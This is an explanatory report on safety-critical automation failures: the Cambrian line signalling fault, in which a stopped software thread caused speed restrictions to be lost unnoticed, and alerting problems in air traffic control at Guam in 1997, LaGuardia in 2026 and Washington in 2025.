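The server also kept a copy of each restriction in a database, in two forms. One gave the location in kilometres, for the terminal, and the other gave the distance from the nearest group of transponders, for the radio block centre. Both forms had the same identity, such as "TSR01", so that the software could match them. The failure most likely began when one of these identities became corrupted, which left a record without a match.

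This had no immediate effect, because the server read the database only when it restarted or took over from its standby. The Operation thread then looked for matching pairs of records. When it found a record without a match, it stopped with an "unknown exception" message. The programmers had not included a check for corrupt data or a routine to recover from the error.

The other two threads kept running. They sent messages every half second to confirm that their links to the radio block centre and the terminal still worked, and a broken link would have raised an alarm. But both links were intact, and nothing monitored the Operation thread between them. Trains still received the right limits because the radio block centre held them. The system could have stayed like this indefinitely unless a signaller tried to change a restriction and got an error message.

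The restart on 19 October then erased the restrictions from the radio block centre, and the stopped thread could not replace them. The thread also could not update the terminal, which received new data only when the thread found a change. The terminal therefore still showed all the restrictions as in force, as they had been before the restart.

There were two small clues. After a normal restart, the flags turned red, disappeared and came back green one at a time as each restriction loaded. With the Operation thread stopped, they all came back green at once, but signallers were not required to watch the flags return. The exception message would have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and neither the technicians' training nor the manual explained what it meant.

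A standby server offered no protection against this fault. It copied the main server's database every five seconds, so it would have copied the corrupt record too.

### A check that depended on the same thread

The European specification required ERTMS to manage speed limits to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, with a target of less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. It made no exception for temporary limits. Ansaldo designed the radio block centre to SIL 4 but GEST only to SIL 2. GEST's designers recognised that it was not good enough to reload the restrictions automatically on its own, so they also relied on the signallers' visual check.

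Suppose the reload fails after one restart in 1,000, and the signallers' check independently misses one failed reload in 1,000. Trains would then run without their restrictions after one restart in a million, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. But if the fault that stops the reload also freezes the display, the check misses every failed reload, and trains would run without their restrictions about once in 90 years. The two failures were linked in this way at Machynlleth, because the reload and the display both depended on the Operation thread.

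Ansaldo had identified the hazard, and its hazard log required the data on the terminal to match the data in the radio block centre at all times. Engineers in France then wrote the software specification for a team in Spain, but neither the specification nor the system requirements behind it required the display data to take a separate path from the reload. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know that a separate path was necessary.

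The specification required the terminal to refresh the restrictions regularly, but the thread as built sent it only changes. If the terminal had expected regular updates, it could have raised an alarm when they stopped. Test 27, assigned to this part of the hazard log, included nothing to show that the display would always match the radio block centre, or that the signallers would be warned if the software failed. Ansaldo could not produce any documented analysis of what would happen if a single thread stopped.

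### What the safety case said

Three European standards governed this work. EN 50126 covers safety management throughout a system's life, including the hazard log. EN 50128 covers software development and requires developers to check each stage against the one before. EN 50129 covers approval and requires designers to look for single faults that could defeat the system's protection. It also describes separate safety cases for a reusable product, a type of application and a particular installation.

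EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), has since replaced the standard EN 50128. Developers may keep using EN 50128 until 30 October 2026, according to the Austrian edition of the new standard, OVE's *Bahnanwendungen* (2024).

GEST had no product safety case. Ansaldo's safety report relied instead on LGVEE, a high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg for which the company was adapting the same system. The report stated that the French version met its safety requirements and achieved SIL 2, and that the changes made for Wales preserved this. It did not mention that the French design was unfinished. Hitachi later said that ERTMS was first commissioned on that line on 20 December 2013, nearly three years after the Cambrian system entered full service. Its reply appears in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter Stewart (2020) wrote for the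 British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

Before the French system entered service, engineers changed its radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory. They did this because track maintenance staff on that line, who used the GEST terminal in a different place from the signallers, would otherwise have had to verify the restrictions at the signallers' request after every restart. The change happened to remove the weakness that later appeared in Wales. Ansaldo could have made the same change to the Cambrian system, even after it entered service, but thought the signallers' check made it unnecessary. Network Rail and its independent assessor did not know about the French change.

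### How each party relied on another

The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noted that it had not seen an independent safety assessment of the correct French version of GEST, and gave this observation its most serious grade. Ansaldo replied that its French client, the state railway SNCF, had not required a product safety case, and sent SNCF's review of a document covering the whole French system. SNCF had raised five issues relevant to GEST, all since closed. The assessor accepted this and closed its observation.

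Network Rail's review panel, which decided whether to accept the system, might have asked for more evidence if the assessor had left the observation open. Instead, the panel relied on the assessor, who had relied on SNCF's review of a different project, carried out before that project's design was final. Network Rail had also countersigned Ansaldo's safety report, but it had little experience of ERTMS and had not asked the assessor or its own review groups to examine the GEST specifications critically. Another body certified the ERTMS equipment against European rules, but those rules did not cover GEST, so it did not have to examine GEST in detail.

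Hitachi told RAIB that a product safety case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB considered the documents that Ansaldo supplied an inadequate substitute, and concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the design's weaknesses. That conclusion may be a little optimistic, because Ansaldo's analysts had already identified the right hazard but missed the shared thread, and RAIB could not establish why. A safety case written by the same people might have repeated the mistake, unless it had led an outsider to ask how the data reached the screen.

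### A driver noticed before any monitor did

A driver first reported the missing restrictions almost 11 hours after the restart. The three drivers before him should also have known about them from their weekly notices, but RAIB noted that railway staff rely heavily on the speeds ERTMS displays, and that this may override what they remember. Some of the missing restrictions were hard to notice because a nearby station stop or permanent limit already kept trains slow.

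The control centre could have found the fault sooner from the log kept by SILAM, a maintenance system that recorded data passing between the computers. The log for 27 September, the date of the previous restart, showed GEST sending every restriction and the radio block centre storing it. Comparing SILAM's log with the printed list on 19 October should have shown that all seven restrictions were missing. Nobody was required to make that comparison, and no software made it automatically. In a statement published by RAIB, its chief inspector, Simon French, argued that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to signallers.

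### Evidence lost while restoring the service

The technician restarted the radio block centre at about 10:11, expecting GEST to reload the restrictions. When that failed, the technician restarted the GEST server and tried again. After several more attempts, the technician called Ansaldo's support engineer at about 11:51. The maintenance documents did not cover this situation, so the two improvised a series of tests.

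They first took the main GEST server offline, cleared the standby server's database and restarted the standby so that it would copy any restrictions the radio block centre held. It copied none, which confirmed that the radio block centre had none. They then put the main server back in charge and restarted the radio block centre. A test train received no restrictions, although the flags on the terminal were green.

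Next they let the standby server copy the main server's database and restarted it, but the "unknown exception" message appeared. They then cleared the main server's database, and that server restarted successfully. Staff re-entered all the restrictions by hand and used another test train to confirm that they were reaching the cab. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

This was good diagnostic work. The fault appeared on the second server after it copied the first server's data, and the first server recovered once its data was cleared. But clearing the database also destroyed the record that would have shown which entry was corrupt, if any was. The GEST server saved its event log only on command. Nobody gave the command, and later entries overwrote the evidence. The technician and the engineer saved the SILAM log because such logs had been useful before. Neither Network Rail nor Ansaldo had told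 staff what else to keep.

Data from the trains showed that none had received a temporary speed restriction since the start of service that morning. The SILAM log showed that the restriction data had been correct on 27 September, so any corruption must have occurred in the next 22 days. In the laboratory, stopping the Operation thread was the only failure that reproduced all the symptoms.

RAIB thought a corrupt database had probably stopped the thread, but the records were not enough to prove it, and RAIB could not rule out electrical interference, a power fault or a timing problem. If the database was corrupt, a technician might have changed a character by accident, the software might have written it incorrectly, or the storage hardware might have failed. The maintenance journal contained no record of anyone needing access to the database in that period, which counts against the first explanation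 but does not distinguish between the other two.

### The five recommendations

RAIB made five recommendations in December 2019, and ORR followed them up in a series of letters. ORR closed the first, on Hitachi's safety processes, within a year. After Hitachi reported better safety analysis and new certification, ORR asked how the company recorded its analysis of degraded operation and used it to prevent errors. Hitachi answered, "See previous response", referring to a general description of its procedures. Stewart recorded the recommendation as implemented. The description is weak evidence of that, because Ansaldo also had procedures for hazard analysis when it developed GEST.

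ORR closed the recommendation on preserving evidence in May 2021. Network Rail had explained that the system had no suitable data logger, and that adding one as a separate project would be slow and costly. Hitachi instead supplied an instruction for extracting data after a wrong-side failure, before anyone restarts the equipment (details enclosed with Stewart, 2021). This depends on staff recognising such a failure while under pressure to restore the service. On 20 October, the first manual restart came about nine minutes after the train had passed through the restriction. Network Rail also introduced a daily download, which offers some protection if staff forget the instruction.

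RAIB also recommended that Network Rail have a mandatory procedure for buying safety-critical software as a client. Instead, RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, produced a standard for the whole industry, *Client Safety Assurance of High Integrity Software-Based Systems for Railway Applications*. Network Rail's licence requires it to follow this standard or an equivalent. When ORR closed the recommendation in March 2023, Stewart (2023) described the standard as bringing together practices that the industry should already have been using. The standard should help clients who do not know what to ask for, but it cannot give them the experience that Network Rail lacked when it bought the Cambrian system.

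The last two recommendations stayed open until March 2024. One was about learning from software failures, and in response RSSB created a web page and a library of case studies, mainly from other industries. RAIB had also asked Network Rail to finish classifying ERTMS failures, because the industry's reporting template had left those categories blank since 2008. Stewart's (2024) reasons for closing the recommendation cover the library but not the missing categories.

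The other was for a technical fix, and Hitachi's solution was to store temporary speed restrictions in the radio block centre's non-volatile memory, as on the French line. Network Rail first expected this in summer 2020. Hitachi later gave dates of December 2020 and June 2021, but the new system came into use in May 2022, more than four and a half years after the incident. Tests showed that it had eliminated the failure seen in 2017, but they could not guarantee that the software would always work correctly. The claim that it achieves SIL 4 therefore rests mainly on compliance with EN 50126, 50128 and 50129. Those standards had also applied to the original system, so the claim depends heavily on how thoroughly the assessors examined compliance this time.

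### Would an independent check have caught the fault?

An independent check that read the loaded data from the radio block centre or a train, without going through the Operation thread, would have caught the missing restrictions before any train moved. It would have found seven restrictions on the printed list and none in the radio block centre.

The control centre introduced such checks soon after the incident. At first, staff had to enter all restrictions by hand after a restart and confirm them with a test train. Later, they restarted the radio block centre a second time, checked that the restrictions loaded and verified this independently with the SILAM log. Maintenance staff also checked every day that trains were receiving the restrictions. None of this required new technology, so Network Rail could have made these checks from the start.

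The check would not have revealed the fault before the restart, however, because the radio block centre held the correct restrictions until then, even if the Operation thread had stopped days before. GEST needed to monitor the thread itself to find the problem earlier, as it already monitored its links to the other computers. A comparison with the printed list also cannot reveal a restriction missing from the list. Non-volatile memory is the better remedy for the 2017 failure because the restrictions survive a restart and signallers no longer have to verify a reload while trains are waiting.

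## How controllers use imperfect alerts: experiments, Guam 1997 and LaGuardia 2026

The Cambrian signallers could not tell a correct display from a frozen one. Air traffic controllers have a similar problem with alerts that sound only when the software detects danger, because silence can mean that the traffic is safe or that the alert has failed. They also hear many alerts that need no action. Engineers can change the alert's settings to reduce missed dangers or unnecessary alerts, but reducing one usually increases the other.

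### How a ground conflict alert works

A short-term conflict alert uses the same radar data that controllers see. The software estimates each aircraft's position, height, speed and direction, then projects its path forward, usually in a straight line for up to about two minutes. If two projected paths come within both the horizontal and vertical limits set for the system, the software issues an alert.

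Small errors grow as the software looks further ahead. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 16 nautical miles in two minutes, so an error of two degrees in its estimated direction moves its predicted position by more than half a mile. The software may also lack the controller's instructions. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute and is cleared only to 34,000 feet, 1,000 feet below another aircraft. As it passes 33,000 feet, a straight-line projection puts it at the other aircraft's height in one minute, although it will level off in 30 seconds. An alert at that moment is a nuisance alert, because the controller has already dealt with the problem.

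An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Of 100,000 pairs of aircraft, 20 are heading for a conflict. The software gives each pair a danger score and sounds an alert if the score is above the threshold. Scores for the dangerous pairs and the safe pairs follow normal curves with the same spread, but the dangerous pairs' average is 4.37 standard deviations higher, so the software is very good at telling the two groups apart.

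| Real conflicts caught | Real conflicts missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | about 4 | about 16 | 50% |
| 90% | 2 | about 100 | 15% |
| 99% | 0.2 on average | about 2,040 | 1% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% catches about two more conflicts and adds more than 1,900 false alerts. Almost all the extra alerts are false because harmless pairs outnumber dangerous ones by about 5,000 to one. To make half of all alerts real, the engineers would have to accept missing more than a fifth of the conflicts.

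An alert that is usually false still carries information. At the most sensitive setting, an alert raises the chance that a pair of aircraft is in danger from one in 5,000 to about one in 100. That justifies a quick look at the screen if the controller has time for about 100 looks per real conflict.

### How many alerts need no action

Field measurements confirm that unnecessary alerts, or nuisance alerts, are common. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated the share of nuisance alerts at American en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. They based their estimates on how long alerts lasted and how often and when controllers responded. In en-route centres, the estimates were 62% for conflict alerts and 91% for minimum safe altitude warnings, which are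 issued when an aircraft is too low. In terminal facilities, they were 44% and 61%.

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a more extreme case from upper airspace in West Africa. Experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from an 11-month period, about one a day, and classified 313 as false. That is 99.4%, although the abstract gives 99.9%. Controllers could anticipate conflicts with other, accurate tools, including one that compared flight plans and another that checked whether aircraft were keeping to their cleared heights. The paper warns that controllers may come to disregard an alert that is so often false, especially if it shares a sound with other alarms.

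Frequent false alerts can lead controllers to stop responding to real ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. The concern is reasonable, but a high rate of false alerts does not by itself show that this has happened.

### Did controllers ignore real alerts?

Wickens and colleagues looked for the effect in American en-route centres by studying aircraft radar tracks before and after each alert. They noted whether the alert was true or false, whether either aircraft changed course or height, and how long any response took. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts and judged 45% of them false, with rates from 28% to 58%. Their conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports 497 alerts, 47% of them false, and five facilities.

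Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers at the centres with the highest false-alert rates missed more true alerts or responded more slowly, as would be expected if false alerts made them complacent. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but these did not appear to be true alerts. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

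This is good evidence against a large cry wolf effect, but it does not rule out a small one. About 270 of the alerts were true, or roughly 54 per facility. If controllers at one facility ignored one true alert in 50, the researchers would expect to find only about one case. Even that rate could matter in a system that handles millions of flights.

The findings also led to different advice. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the conflict alert's algorithms, except perhaps to help with conflicts that are hard to visualise. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, had recommended changing both the algorithms and the way alerts appear. Both recommendations can be right, because nuisance alerts may take up controllers' attention without making them miss real conflicts.

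### What happens when the aid is wrong

Laboratory results are less reassuring. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting…* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports an experiment in which student pilots had to keep up a tracking task similar to flying while watching for conflicts on a traffic display. As the alert produced more false alarms, the students followed it less often and did better at the tracking task. This was probably a sensible choice, since responding to false alerts would have distracted them from the tracking task.

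Other experiments tested whether people notice a conflict when the aid fails. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, used experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposal for pilots to share responsibility for separation. In the first experiment, a reliable conflict-detection aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

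Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, people who had been using higher levels of it were worse at detecting collisions, according to General Aviation News (2009). She argued that heavily automated systems leave controllers out of the decisions, which makes it hard for them to take over.

These results are compatible with the field study because the researchers measured different behaviour. Wickens and colleagues studied whether controllers responded when an alert sounded. Metzger and Parasuraman, like Sethumadhavan, tested what people detected when the automation was wrong or had failed. A controller can respond promptly to every alert and still miss a conflict because no alert sounded. Researchers cannot learn how common this is by counting alerts in the field.

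The participants' situations also differed. Working controllers follow the traffic continuously, so the alert usually confirms or corrects a judgement they have already made. A student pilot with a demanding second task depends more on the alert to decide where to look. There is a hint of the same pattern in the field data, where controllers depended more on the alert to detect conflicts that were hard to visualise. Those are the cases in which the alert is most useful and a missed alert would do the most harm.

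### Training with deliberate failures

Training has to preserve controllers' manual skills and help them notice when an aid fails. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ATM Automation* (2016), a guide for air traffic organisations, covers both and criticises training that teaches people how to operate a system without explaining how it works.

An instructor can address the loss of skill by having controllers work in a simulator with the aid switched off. To practise noticing a failure, however, controllers need an aid that appears to work but misses a conflict, because a blank screen makes the failure obvious. The Zurich controllers had no such clue on the night of the Überlingen collision.

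Such exercises let controllers experience the aid being wrong, which may not happen in years of normal work. But controllers expect failures in a simulator, so good results there are stronger evidence that they can recover from a failure than that they will notice one on an ordinary shift. Explaining how the aid works may help more, because controllers then know when to expect a failure. For example, a controller who knows that the software cannot reliably follow a group of vehicles has a reason to check that group by eye.

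### Guam: a warning that staff had switched off

At about 01:42 on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into Nimitz Hill on Guam, about three miles short of the airport. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), 228 of the 254 people on board died. The glideslope, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service for rebuilding. The crew therefore had to descend in steps, staying above a minimum height on each part of the approach.

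Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which was supposed to alert a controller whenever an aircraft was too low or the software predicted that it soon would be, so that the controller could warn the crew. The system produced so many nuisance alerts that staff changed its settings in March 1993. Under the new settings, it could issue alerts only for aircraft between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar. That ring covers less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and the airport was not in it.

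The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) follows the change through the next four years. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre had reportedly agreed to use it until they found a better solution, but left no record. The settings came into use in February 1995. That July, an evaluation of the facility reported that the warning was operating but inhibited. It also mentioned a notice to pilots, which investigators could not find. In 1996 the FAA installed new software at Guam with the same settings.

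After the accident, the FAA's technical centre simulated the flight without the restriction. The NTSB reported that the warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. Twenty-four seconds later, the captain was still asking whether the glideslope was working. The radar controller would have had to alert the tower, the tower to alert the crew, and the crew to climb at once. That was probably possible in 64 seconds, though nobody can be sure they would have reacted in time.

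The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's poor briefing and execution of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor him effectively. Its *KAL801 Findings* (2022) also name the FAA's deliberate inhibition of the warning as a contributing factor and call the FAA's quality assurance for the system inadequate.

The FAA did not require inspectors to test the altitude warning when they commissioned a new radar, which left a gap in assurance before use. Audit after use came closer to preventing the accident, since evaluators found the restriction in 1995, two years earlier. But no one removed it after their report, and it remained in the next software release.

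The FAA restored the warning at Guam on 23 August, 17 days after the crash, and adjusted its settings to reduce nuisance alerts. Controllers still received about 18 a day, or one every 80 minutes. That is a lot, but the quick repair suggests that a setting between the original flood of alerts and almost none had been available all along. The FAA also rechecked all 193 sites with the system. It found settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, that did not match a new radar, and test flights revealed a previously unknown area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was inhibited.

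### LaGuardia: a warning without reliable tracks

The inhibition at Guam was deliberate, but nobody had switched off the runway alert at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Technicians had done its weekly maintenance the day before it failed to warn of a collision. At 23:37 on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing on runway 4 struck a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and six people were seriously injured.

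The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the sequence of events, but all of its findings could change. The NTSB's web page on the accident, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), includes the same warning in its 23 April update. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

LaGuardia had Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X), which combines data from radar, radio receivers and aircraft transponders to show controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground. It alerts controllers when it predicts a conflict on a runway. It also controls runway entrance lights, which turn red to warn traffic on a taxiway that an aircraft is approaching or using the runway.

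Seven emergency vehicles were on their way to a United Airlines jet with a reported smell in the cabin. Two controllers were on duty in the LaGuardia tower. One was coordinating the emergency response, so the other was issuing instructions on both the runway and ground frequencies. Delays had also pushed late-evening traffic to more than double the scheduled level, according to *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* (Funk, 2026).

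The controller cleared the jet to land at 23:35:07. Forty seconds later, another transmission blocked the vehicles' first call to the tower. At 23:37:04, when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground, the controller cleared "Truck 1 and company" to cross the same runway. The truck began moving three seconds later. The controller then told the crew to stop. The timings in AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) put this instruction about nine seconds before the collision. The man operating the truck's water turret heard "stop stop stop" but did not know who it was for. When he heard the truck's name, he realised they were already on the runway.

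None of the vehicles carried a transponder, so ASDE-X had to follow them by radar. They were waiting close together, and their radar returns kept merging and separating. The screen showed two targets for the seven vehicles, and the software could not form a track reliable enough to predict a conflict. According to AIN, neither target appeared to cross onto the runway.

Even with a good track, the alert might have come too late. The controller noticed the danger himself about 11 seconds after giving the clearance. The truck had been moving for only about eight of those seconds, so an alert triggered by its movement could have come at most a few seconds before his own warning. Those seconds might have been enough for the truck, which was accelerating towards 30 mph, to stop short of the runway. Soon after the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators needed to do more work to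 determine whether an alert could have prevented it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

ASDE-X did give one correct warning. It was tracking the jet well, and at 23:36:51 it turned on the red entrance lights in front of the waiting truck. The lights stayed on for about 30 seconds, while the truck received its clearance, set off and passed the line where vehicles must hold. They went out about three seconds before the collision, just before the truck reached the runway. This was also by design, because the system turns the lights off two or three seconds before a landing aircraft reaches each crossing.

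The truck's crew therefore had a controller's permission to cross and red lights in front of them, much as the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had an order to descend and an advisory to climb. The NTSB has not yet explained why the truck's crew continued. A tablet in the cab could alert them when they approached a runway but could not detect an impending collision. It would have given the same alert before a safe crossing, so it was little help in judging whether this one was dangerous.

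Staffing on the night of the crash is still in dispute. The NTSB said that having two controllers on duty was consistent with the normal overnight schedule. According to KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*, an unnamed source told CNN in August that two controllers had left work early that night and that the FAA was considering disciplinary action. The controllers' union would not confirm that anyone was being disciplined.

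### A known weakness

The FAA had known for years that vehicles without transponders were hard to track. An early press report, AviationPros' *Ground Vehicles Not Tracked in Newest FAA System*, said that the agency had barred transponders on ground vehicles because it feared interference with aircraft signals, and that it acknowledged ASDE-X had difficulty tracking the vehicles as a result. Yet the FAA's public description of the system, *Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X)*, says it can track vehicles with or without transponders. That claim did not hold for seven vehicles parked close together, though it may be true of a single truck on an open taxiway.

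By May 2025 the FAA had reversed its position and was urging airports with such systems to fit transponders to their vehicles. AIN reported Homendy as saying that nothing indicated any of LaGuardia's fire and rescue vehicles had one. The FAA had identified the weakness ten months before the accident, but its advice did not ensure that airports would act.

### Distrusted, switched off or short of data

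When controllers distrust an alert, the records show that it sounded and that nobody responded in time. When no alert sounds, the reason is harder to establish, but investigators can rerun the recorded tracks through the software with its normal settings. For Guam, this produced a warning, which showed that the inhibition had suppressed it. For LaGuardia, the recorded data did not contain a reliable track of the truck, so the settings were not the problem.

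Each problem needs a different remedy. Reducing nuisance alerts can help when controllers distrust an alert, though the en-route study suggests that organisations should first check whether controllers are ignoring it. A record that an alert sounded does not prove that the controller distrusted it. The tower's conflict alert sounded before the mid-air collision near Washington in January 2025, and investigators still had to establish how the controller had understood the situation. An organisation that switches off an alert needs to record who approved the change and when it expires, and to test that the alert works once it is switched back on.

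Retraining controllers or restoring settings cannot supply missing data. Engineers could let ASDE-X issue alerts from less reliable tracks, but radar returns that merge would then cause more false alerts. Better data can reduce both missed and false alerts. In the invented example above, moving the average scores one more standard deviation apart would cut false alerts at the 99% setting from about 2,040 to about 116.

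After LaGuardia, the FAA sped up grants for vehicle transmitters. Tucson International Airport received $250,000 and expects its equipment to work by the end of 2026, according to Smith in *Tucson International getting gear to improve runway safety*. In Phoenix, the city's aviation department and the manufacturer Honeywell plan to test a collision alert called SURF-A with ground vehicles at three airports, as Daleo (2026) reports in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*. SURF-A alerts pilots directly, so they would not have to wait for a controller to notice a warning and find a gap on the radio.

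## Near misses recorded but not acted on: the Washington mid-air collision of 2025

The mid-air collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 killed 67 people. Data on the danger already existed, unlike at LaGuardia, where the software had no reliable track of the fire truck. For more than three years, radar had recorded helicopters and airliners passing close to each other around Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport about 13 times a day. Pilots had reported close calls, and the tower's controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route. The FAA did not remove the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts until six weeks after the collision.

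### A helicopter route under a landing path

American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was approaching from the south that night. To make room between arrivals, the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33, which is shorter and takes about 4% of the airport's arrivals. Jets cross the Potomac to reach it. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying down the east side of the river on Helicopter Route 4, where the maximum height was 200 feet. According to the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), a helicopter at that height over the east bank would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the standard glidepath. The gap would have been smaller if the helicopter flew further out over the water.

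The tower relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The rules set no minimum distance for it. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains how this failed. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet, then 6.5 nautical miles away. Poor reception cut out the word "circling", which might have told them that the jet would turn towards their side of the river. The instructor pilot answered almost at once that he had the traffic in sight. He was probably looking at another aircraft, because several were approaching in the dark and each was only a point of light.

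The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, well above the helicopter's limit of 200 feet. The helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet low, an error within the permitted tolerances, and the crew probably believed they were below the limit.

### The warnings in the tower and the cockpit

The tower's conflict alert went off about 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and about six seconds later he asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they could see the jet. He then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight.

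Homendy gave Congress the investigators' full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. In the half-hour before the collision, the conflict alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions. It sounded and looked the same however serious the conflict was. The controller responded to it with a question, but the rules called for a safety alert, which would have told a crew where the other aircraft was and, if possible, how to avoid it. He was handling 12 aircraft, and he expected the helicopter to keep clear because its crew had said it would.

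The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft was about 450 feet up and turning to line up with the runway. A traffic advisory only prompts pilots to look for the other aircraft. No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS II does not issue one to a descending aircraft below 900 feet. Its designers chose that limit to avoid frequent unnecessary advisories near airports, given the technology they had. Below 400 feet, the system also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud.

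ACAS Xa, the approved successor to TCAS II, has the same height limits. In simulations of this encounter, it would have issued its traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory. When investigators changed the logic to allow resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. This result covers only one encounter and does not show how many crews would receive unnecessary instructions seconds before landing. The NTSB sensibly asked the FAA to study lower limits before requiring them.

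The helicopter had no built-in system that could warn its crew. An app on their tablets could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots seldom watched their tablets on this low route and could not have heard an alert over the noise.

### Thirteen encounters a day

After the accident, analysts searched the radar data for October 2021 to December 2024. In those 39 months, 944,179 commercial flights landed at or took off from the airport. The rates below are calculated from the NTSB's counts of encounters with helicopters at three thresholds.

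| Horizontal distance | Height difference | Encounters | Average frequency | Per commercial flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 12.8 a day | 1 in 62 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 every 6 days | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 every 14 days | 1 in 11,100 |

The 15,214 encounters include the 210 and the 85. The NTSB reports the 85 as 0.004% of flights, but dividing 85 by the number of flights gives 0.009%. About 96% of the encounters involved an arriving aircraft. If half the flights were arrivals, a helicopter came within the widest threshold of about one arrival in 32.

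Most of these 15,214 encounters were not near-collisions, because a route beneath a landing path brings aircraft within a mile and 400 feet of each other even when everyone follows the rules. But without visual separation, controllers at this airport had to keep a helicopter and an airliner at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, and every encounter was inside both limits. The count therefore measures how often safety depended on someone seeing another aircraft and avoiding it, except where the standard had been broken.

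A separate search of radar tracks from January 2018 to February 2025 found 348 encounters within 500 feet involving helicopters on Routes 1 and 4. The NTSB gives an average of 5.6 a month, but 348 encounters over the stated 86 months is about four a month. An average of 5.6 would fit 62 months of data.

Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, about 18 a year. In April 2024, one crew passed about 300 feet above a helicopter after a TCAS alert but no warning from the tower. Another pilot, landing on runway 33, had to change course about 400 feet above the ground. Controllers filed 90 mandatory reports of such close calls in 11 years. Some events may have been reported in more than one system.

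The radar data also showed that between January 2024 and January 2025, 523 helicopter flights used the part of Route 4 where the collision happened, and 260 of them flew above the maximum height at some point.

### Who held the records

The records belonged to several organisations, some of which could not see what the others had. Much of the data went to ASIAS, a programme in which the FAA and airlines pool safety information. Two FAA systems held the most useful measurements. ARIA scores encounters by the aircraft's current distance apart, likely closest distance and closing speed. PDARS combines radar data into complete flight paths.

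| Record | Who could use it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA encounter scores | FAA, ASIAS | FAA staff reviewed flagged events one by one |
| PDARS flight paths | FAA | Mainly studied traffic efficiency |
| Airliners' TCAS data | Each airline, ASIAS | PSA, which operated flight 5342, reviewed its own advisories, often months later |
| Airline pilots' confidential reports | Airlines, ASIAS | PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports |
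| Controllers' reports | FAA, ASIAS | Tower staff used reports to identify danger spots |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | No reports about this area |

ARIA, the closest thing to an automatic trigger, flagged encounters whose scores crossed a set threshold and sent them to a quality assurance team. According to the analysis Homendy presented, the team's reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether people had followed the rules. Since visual separation has no minimum distance, even a very close pass could comply. From June 2022 to May 2025, ARIA flagged 874 events around the airport. The FAA's air traffic organisation classified none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period.

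The reviewers did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same event and did not involve the operators. The FAA also did not routinely add up the encounters that ARIA and PDARS had recorded. A reviewer could close many files without learning how many similar events had happened at the same place.

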